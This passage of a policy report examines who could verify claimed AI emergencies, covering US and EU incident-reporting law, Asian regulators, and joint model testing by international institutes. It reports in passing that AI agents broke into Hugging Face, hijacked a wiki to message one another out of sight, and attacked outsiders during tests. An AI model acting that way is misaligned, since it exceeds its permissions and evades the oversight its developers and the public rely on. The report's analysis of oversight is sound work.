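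The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

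Michael will build the system through which developers report, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It could fill a gap that Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) described in September. The administration's unpublished plan for overseeing advanced models included no process for companies to report publicly on harm that models caused before release. The companies that had seen the plan were largely relying on memory for what it contained. Officials would learn more from a warning system at the Pentagon, but the public might learn nothing from it.

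The Force would have some advantages over the US centre as a verifier. It can take up a case on the president's authority, which gives it some mandate, and its leaders can ask intelligence agencies and the Pentagon for records that a standards agency might wait weeks for. It responded to Anthropic within a day. But it has not shown that it can interpret an agent's logs. None of its four leaders is an AI researcher, so it would have to borrow specialists, perhaps from the centre.

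The Force's lack of independence is a bigger problem. It answers to the president, and in October it made the claim that needed checking. It can publish whatever the White House approves, but if its experts had concluded that "fraudulent" was the wrong word, nobody would have had a duty to tell the public.

### Where US incident reports go

US law does require some reports of incidents that involve AI. The duties fall on different people, and the reports go to different offices.

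| Source of the duty | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-AI law | Frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Federal electricity rules | Power companies | Department of Energy | 1 hour, if a cyberattack interrupts supply |
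| Federal information-security rules | Federal agencies | CISA, the cyber-defence agency | 1 hour |
| The 2022 law on critical infrastructure | Infrastructure operators | CISA | 72 hours, once the final rule applies |
| The Force's demand | All AI companies | Not specified | "Immediately" |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could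 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The October incidents fall far short of that threshold, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them to California. The law also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, which may exclude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Even the break-in at Hugging Face could fall outside the definition, because it injured nobody.

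An attack on a power grid that killed people would probably count as a reportable incident, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers it. In Philadelphia, discovery took 72 days, and a developer that never searched its transcripts might not discover an incident at all. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary, which will help people spot trends but not check a minister's or president's claim in the week it is made.

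New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A New York report would arrive in time for a verifier to use in a provisional finding, but it would still depend on the developer recognising its own model's work.

Federal reporting duties fall mainly on victims. A power company that loses supply because of a cyberattack must alert the Department of Energy within an hour, so the government would learn about a blackout quickly. The State Department would have had to notify CISA if the visa applications had compromised its systems. They had not, so it probably had nothing to report, and a false application submitted through the proper form may not look like a security incident to anyone.

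None of these laws requires anyone to send reports to the US centre. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and the centre has no right to ask for them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets such reports directly from developers. After an attack on an American grid, the victim's evidence would go to the Department of Energy and CISA, while the developer's evidence, if any, would go to state officials in California or New York. A verifier would need both to say whether an AI system was responsible, but nobody has a legal duty to combine them.

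The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, suspend or restrict the development or use of an advanced model after finding in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, argued after the summer's break-ins that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". The centre's staff would be the obvious people to draft such a finding. But the department would then be using a power that depended on its own claim, so somebody outside it would have to check the evidence.

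## The EU AI Office and other members backed by law

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained powers in August 2026 to demand information from AI developers, fine them, test their models and take dangerous ones off the market. Its AI Office does this work, so the network has at least one member that does not rely entirely on developers cooperating voluntarily. American officials would probably need a new law to take a dangerous model off the market.

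The powers cover *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

### What the Commission can demand

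Article 91 of the AI Act, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lets the Commission ask a developer for the records the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. That would probably include an agent's activity logs. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission chooses the deadline, so in an emergency it could ask for a reply within days.

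Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, or to judge compliance when the developer's answers are not enough. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by issuing a formal alert. Before testing any model, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat.

The rules on access would suit a replay well. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it and the same access as the developer's employees, at every level. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the work, which could mean it has to switch off the model's safety filters. The Commission can also order the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do. The UK institute gets some of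 this access by agreement, but the Commission could demand it from a company that wanted to hide something.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, along with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

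Article 101 backs all of this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access, ignores a corrective measure or gives misleading answers. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### From the first requests to possible proceedings

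The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the start date three days in advance. The implementing regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

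According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission first used the powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

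In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins by their models, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the questions cover how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. These are good questions for a verifier, but it is striking that the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there were.

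By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information. The Commission has not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine against either company.

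The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This is a sensible way to improve a company's safety practices over a year, but it would be poorly suited to checking a minister's claim of an AI emergency in a week.

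Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to provide Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect. The UK institute, which had no such powers, had tested Mythos in April.

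### Two days to report a blackout

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a developer whose model poses a systemic risk to tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, though Meta refused to when it came out in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed still has the legal duty, but could argue about what counts as undue delay.

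The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day limit also applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. If a minister publicly blamed a named model for a blackout, its developer would probably have to report the incident without waiting for proof.

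The two-day rule may have a loophole, however. BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways* describes the rule as covering "serious and irreversible" disruption, which is also the Act's wording. Engineers usually restore power within hours or days, so a developer could claim that a blackout was reversible and that a longer deadline applied.

The first report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's involvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also calls for developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices a problem.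 These records would help a verifier more than any of the deadlines would.

### One report, from OpenAI to Brussels

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

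Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any, because the incident does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories, as nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. Regnier said companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned to take, which suggests officials intended to examine the contents.

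The Office does not have to act on a report it receives. It can file the report, talk to the developer, send an Article 91 request, or consult the Board and begin an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. But it can ask for logs or order interim measures without waiting for that process, so the law allows a provisional answer within a week.

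The Commission has been much slower. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the Commission's targeted requests became public 85 days later, on 14 October. It was still assessing the replies almost 20 weeks after the admission. The Commission did not have its powers for the first 12 days after the admission, and no emergency was in progress, so it could probably move faster in one.

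Accounts also differ on how the EU learned of that break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were in a better position to know. On either account, the Commission learned about the incidents from the companies and told the public nothing about them.

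### Models that never reached the market

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models, such as the main model that broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before a model's release is exempt. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty.

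But it is reasonable to argue that a company already selling models in the EU must also control the dangers of building its next one. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, and the Code's safety chapter applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, Article 55 applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and a company could reply that an experimental model it has never offered to anyone is not yet such a model.

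No court has settled the issue. In the meantime, a developer could answer the Commission's questions while denying that it had to, to avoid both a fine and a precedent. Complete answers would be enough for a verifier. If the developer refused, a court might take years to decide whether the Commission had a right to the logs.

### Claims by Brussels and claims by a member state

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* shows. If the Commission president announced that an AI system had attacked Europe's power grids, the Office would be checking a statement by its own institution. The Commission could also act on its own claim by ordering interim measures against the model it blamed.

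The Commission already has a political interest in such incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has pressed for a global agreement on AI, citing the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of international incident that is likely to recur. She may well be right, but the Commission is also investigating the break-in, and a finding that it was minor would weaken her case.

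The 60-member Scientific Panel offers some protection. Its experts are not Commission officials, and they can alert the Office to a risk or ask it to demand information from a developer. They cannot demand information themselves, and under Article 91 the Commission "may" act on their request but does not have to. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must check whether they have ties to AI developers, including contracts from the previous 12 months. The implementing regulation does not set a comparable test for ties to governments or to the Commission.

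The Office would be more credible when checking a national government's claim. EU commissioners may not take instructions from member states, and the Office doesn't need the claimant's permission to question a developer. If Hungary or Spain blamed an AI agent for a blackout, the Office could ask the developer whether it had logged any such activity. The claimant would have a seat on the Board, which the Office has to consult before an evaluation, but the Board can't veto the evaluation.

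The Office would still have only part of the evidence, because Articles 91 and 92 apply to developers of general-purpose models, not to grid operators, ministries or the people who used the model. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, operators of essential services must report attacks to national authorities, with an early warning due within 24 hours. In this case those authorities would belong to the government that had made the claim. The Office could ask them to share what they knew, but the AI Act gives it no power to fine them for refusing.

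The AI Office's technical skill is harder to judge. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the Office's staff in 2025 but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites the UK institute as a model because it pays more, hires faster and seeks out candidates in California. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser should help.

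In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes in the November newsletter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories note that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The EU's power to demand information from developers is much less useful if it lacks people who can check whether that information is true.

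Publication also depends on the Commission. The Commission can announce a finding without the developer's consent, but it must protect business secrets and other confidential information. The Act doesn't entitle the Office's scientists to publish a conclusion that the Commission would prefer to withhold. The Office therefore passes the publication test for claims by developers, probably passes it for claims by a member state, and fails it for claims by the Commission.

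### The national-security exclusion

A government might also argue that the Commission has no authority over the matter. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the task.

An attack on a power grid could easily become a national-security matter. In 2020 the Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that the Court distinguishes national security from ordinary public security partly by how serious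 the threat is. A government that describes an attack in graver terms therefore has a better argument both for keeping the EU out and for emergency powers, which makes it easiest to keep the EU from checking the claims that most need it.

However, the exclusion should not protect the developer. A commercial model that thousands of businesses use does not become an exclusively military system because it attacked a power station or because an army also uses it, so the Office could still question the company that made it. The Court has also held that the security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when they impose duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's wording conflicts with that ruling because it also covers private bodies, but the Court has not yet decided a case on that wording.

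The government could still withhold its own evidence, because the EU treaties allow a member state to keep back information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A ministry could give the Commission a summary of an intelligence assessment and keep the logs. If the agent that caused the blackout was the government's own military system, the exclusion would cover the system itself, and this is when the government would have most reason to blame someone else.

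Vogiatzoglou warns that some governments may stretch the exclusion, and cites the Pegasus affair, in which several European governments used spyware against journalists and politicians and invoked national security to resist scrutiny.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It gives investigative power to the Ministry of Science and ICT, not to the country's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. If the ministry suspects a breach of the Act's main duties or receives a complaint, it can order an AI company to submit material, and its officials can enter the company's offices and inspect its records. The ministry can also order the company to stop or correct the breach.

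The penalties are weak. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), hundreds of times less than the EU's €15 million. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, when it would impose no fines and investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. A deadly attack on the grid would qualify for investigation. But a frontier developer in California could treat the fine as a minor expense, and would probably worry more about its reputation and its access to the Korean market.

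Developers of the largest models must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must report to the ministry on how they have done so. The Act sets no specific deadline for reporting an individual incident, but Korean law requires online service companies to report a hack within 24 hours to the same ministry or its internet security agency. For some attacks, one ministry could therefore get evidence from both the victim and the developer and ask its own researchers to interpret it, which is a better arrangement than Washington's.

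But the ministry answers to the president, and a recent South Korean president used a technical claim to defend emergency powers. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Election Commission. He later justified this partly by saying that inspectors had found its computer systems easy to hack. The Constitutional Court rejected his justification and removed him from office in April 2025. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a court can be a better check on a president than a research institute inside the government. The AI Basic Act also excludes AI that the state uses only for defence or national security.

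Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and to give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the social network X for improvements after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, but it could not have fined X under the Act for refusing.

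Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency also does cybersecurity work, so it could give the institute expert help with a victim's logs. Like its Korean counterpart, the institute would need another part of government to approach a reluctant developer.

France's institute, INESIA, brings together existing organisations, including the national cyber agency, ANSSI. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly direct INESIA. It has no compulsory powers of its own over AI developers, who send their reports to Brussels.

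### Where the law and the experts are

Few members of the network have both legal power and technical skill. The Commission has the strongest legal powers but is still building its team, while the most skilled team, at the UK institute, has none. Korea's ministry has access to both, but its fines would have little effect on a frontier developer.

| Member | Institute and parent body | Compulsory powers over AI developers | Where developers report AI incidents |
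|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Office, part of the Commission | Information, model access and corrective measures; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Office |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research body | Held by the science ministry; fines up to 30 million won | Science ministry, with no fixed deadline |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a public IT agency | Government can investigate, but without penalties | No compulsory channel |
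| France | INESIA, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | None of its own | AI Office, under EU law |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office since July 2026 (previously in the science and technology department) | None | No compulsory channel |
| United States | CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), in the Commerce Department | None | State offices, not the centre |

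The Commission could add expertise more easily than the UK institute could gain legal powers, which would require an Act of Parliament. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, and it can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a further selection procedure. More experts would not make the Commission a neutral judge of its own claims, though, and no institute in the table has a legal guarantee of independence from the government or Commission it belongs to.

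## The network: joint tests, shared methods and the limits of shared information

In theory, the network could make up for what its members lack individually. The Commission would contribute its legal powers and the UK institute its specialists, and a finding from ten jurisdictions would be harder to dismiss as one government's version of events. But the members set up the network to compare methods of testing AI, and they have no agreed procedure for investigating an incident together.

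### A forum that depends on goodwill

The network's founding document is its *Mission Statement* (2024), a short text that the ten members adopted in San Francisco. It is not a treaty. It describes the network as "a forum" and sets out what members "plan" to do in four areas: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. All four plans include the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could withhold a test result without breaking a promise. The statement provides for no secretariat, budget or voting procedure and does not mention incidents.

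The members seem to decide by consensus. In February 2026 they published a list of points about testing on which they agreed, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes as a "preliminary consensus". Consensus works well enough for technical advice, but a government whose claim was being examined could hold up a joint report by disagreeing with it. The other institutes could still publish under their own names, as far as their governments allowed.

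The United States was the network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In December 2025 the UK became "Network Coordinator", which involves helping to shape the members' work on measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The role does not appear to give the UK institute authority over the others, and it would put the institute in an awkward position if the network ever discussed a British claim like the one about the DWP.

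Each institute appears to pay for its own staff and computing. The burden is uneven, and Singapore has done much of the work in the joint tests.

The network therefore has no mandate to verify claimed AI emergencies. Countries have agreed rules on which of them investigates a plane crash, but the network has no such rules for AI incidents. If Kenya's government blamed an AI agent for a blackout, its institute could ask the other nine members for help, but they could all decline.

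### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy, well-known tests because they wanted to learn about working together, not about the model. One was a set of school-level maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer in the text, to see whether the model would make one up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

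| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after joint checking (%) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 percentage points apart. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was almost identical to the US score.

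The reading comprehension test used the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). The gap in these scores had a different cause, the teams' prompting. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave only basic instructions. None of the three had made a mistake. The US score reflects what the model can do with careful prompting, and the other two reflect its performance without much help.

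The maths result is probably the best evidence that the network could be useful in an emergency. Singapore might not have noticed on its own that its software was lowering the score, and the other two teams helped it find the problem within weeks. But they could do so only because anyone could download the model, the questions were public, and no company or ministry had a reason to object when the teams swapped logs.

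The three institutes also discussed *pre-registration*, which means recording an experiment's design before running it. In a political dispute, a plan published in advance would help to show that a changed result was an honest correction. If Singapore had changed its result to match Washington's during an argument over who had attacked a power grid, sceptics would have suspected pressure.

### Ten languages, then agents

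Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise and published first results in February 2025, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Nine members took part, all except the United States. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the models' safeguards worked as well in nine other languages as in English. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results were generally slightly worse in the other languages than in English.

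Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. The other members mostly translated prompts and graded answers, so the nine members named on the report did not each run a separate experiment.

Grading was difficult. An AI model graded each answer first, and people then checked its grades. They disagreed with the model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The Korean team also found significant differences among its four reviewers, and a reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement could not do so under Canadian law, because *The Waste Land* had been out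 of copyright there since 2016.

A joint finding about an incident would run into the same problem. The institutes might agree on every action an agent took and still disagree over whether to call those actions "unauthorised" or "deceptive", as American officials and Anthropic did in October. They would do better to agree on definitions of these terms before looking at the logs.

The third exercise, in mid-2025, was the first to test agents. The same nine members took part, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nothing could affect the real world. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The members' figures still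 differed slightly. For the safer agent's results in English, France reported a pass rate of 60% and Canada 57.1%.

The UK led the other strand, on hacking. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Each institute then varied different settings, so the results are better evidence about the settings than about whether the institutes would have agreed. They also show that agents can be erratic, since on the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks and the other did on 39.

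Such inconsistency could make careful institutes appear to contradict each other. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, two institutes that each try it once will get different results half the time, even if they run it identically. Suppose the agent broke in three times when one institute replayed an attack on a grid ten times, but never broke in when another institute did the same. Neither result would be surprising if the true success rate were about 15%, but a minister could quote whichever suited the government. A joint finding would need many attempts by each institute and a range of results instead of a single verdict.

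The report on the third exercise also contradicts itself. In the detailed analysis, raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made Model E worse and barely affected Model F, but the summary of findings swaps the two models. This is surely a slip, and it did no harm in a study of anonymous models. In a report on an attack, the same mistake could mean accusing the wrong company.

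Smaller groups have continued the joint work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak data during routine use, without being attacked. The UK and US institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Two institutes with similar interests can evidently organise a test more easily than ten can, so the first joint finding in an emergency would probably come from a pair.

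### A name without "safety"

The members renamed the network at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government presented the change as a "re-focus" on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, which would help it keep pace with the technology. Kanishka Narayan linked the change to public trust, which he called necessary for people to benefit from AI. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

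The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. A critic could reasonably conclude that governments had lost interest in the dangers of AI and now wanted help in selling it. The network's own documents partly support this view. Its 2024 mission statement emphasises minimising harm, whereas its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), opens with the need to build trust and "support confident adoption". One of that document's example reasons for testing involves software that screens job applicants.

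But the same guidance also lists the risk of cyber misuse as a reason to test a model, so the members have not abandoned the subject. The new name also did little to weaken the network as a potential verifier, because the old network had no role in incidents either. "Measurement" may even suit a verifier better, because if a body with "safety" in its name blamed an AI system for a blackout, sceptics could say that it had been looking for such a case all along.

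The network's members completed the guidance in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. It advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, record every change they make to a test and check automated grading against human judgement. An investigator could use all of this advice, but what the guidance leaves out matters more. It covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically. It excludes tests of agents (though it says many of its practices apply to them), tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results.

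The guidance does not cover a replay like the UK institute's in October, because a replay tests how an agent is likely to behave and someone then has to interpret the outcome. The members knew from the start that they would need to work on interpretation, and the mission statement lists shared approaches to interpreting tests among their plans.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says more guidance will follow, particularly on agents. The first document took about seven months after the discussions in San Diego, and it covered what was probably the easiest part of the subject. The network works at the speed of a standards committee, which is reasonable for its purpose but far too slow to produce a finding within a week.

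### What members can show one another

Members can easily share testing methods. The pilot used two testing tools that anyone can download, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and Singapore published the test questions from the second exercise. Evidence from an incident is harder to share because it may contain company secrets, personal data or instructions that would help another attacker.

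In February 2026 the members had still not settled what information evaluators should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). In July, according to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as hacking datasets or successful jailbreaks. That is a sensible rule for publication. Under it, the public could not recheck a finding that depended on an attacker's code, but another institute could if it received the code privately.

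The British and American institutes have the closest relationship. In April 2024, before the network existed, their governments signed a memorandum that the institutes would share information on the capabilities and risks of AI models, carry out at least one joint test and explore staff exchanges. By that November they had tested an Anthropic model together. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the US institute's future could hamper the cooperation. British testing was interrupted in September 2026 despite the memorandum.

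In the joint tests of American models, both institutes had their own arrangements with the developer. A third member without one would be harder to include. The institutes' agreements with developers are not fully public, but a company that lends a government an unreleased model will almost certainly restrict who else can see it. After the July incident, even the UK institute and Anthropic limited the complete transcripts to a few researchers on each side. An institute that passed such material to another member without permission would risk losing access to the next model.

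The law also restricts what officials can share. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and loses their job. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange developers' confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement, but neither the UK institute nor the US centre is a regulator. The Commission could therefore force OpenAI to hand over an agent's logs but be unable to show them to the British specialists best able to read them, although it could share its conclusions more easily.

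Classified material would divide the members further. A government normally may not pass on an ally's intelligence without the ally's consent. Four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes alliance and exchange intelligence routinely. If an American agency traced an attack to an AI system, the British institute might see the evidence, but Kenya's and Singapore's probably would not. Those two institutes would then have to endorse the conclusion on trust or take no position.

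The UK institute's incident in July 2026 would have been a good occasion to share information. Two days before its agents began attacking outsiders, the institute published its summary of the Seoul meeting, where members had discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The members' earlier work had encouraged evaluators to give agents more freedom. Seah and colleagues had found that missing files and failed internet connections spoiled many hacking tests, and recommended making sure that agents had the resources to complete every task. Any member that had responded by giving agents more internet access needed to hear about the UK incident quickly.

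It is unclear whether the UK institute warned the other members through the network. They could read its public report on 4 August, a week after the alert. A private warning on the first day would have been more useful, and advising members to check whether their agents could reach the internet would not have revealed any company's secrets.

### How far the United States still takes part

The United States helped lead the pilot, but it does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. It contributed indirectly to the third, whose hacking strand used the US centre's version of one set of tasks. It also attended the directors' meeting in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

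In a February 2026 statement, NIST explained why the US takes part in the network. The centre wants to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. Other governments no doubt pursue their own interests in the network too, but few would say so as openly. The statement makes it harder to present a joint finding as neutral, especially to a country that Washington considers authoritarian.

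American influence on the network's methods remains strong. The July guidance builds on a NIST document about testing AI models and repeatedly refers readers to it. But the three accompanying papers came from Singapore, Canada and France. The United States is still a member, but after September the others could not count on its help in an emergency that embarrassed the White House or an American company.

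### Whether agreement would be convincing

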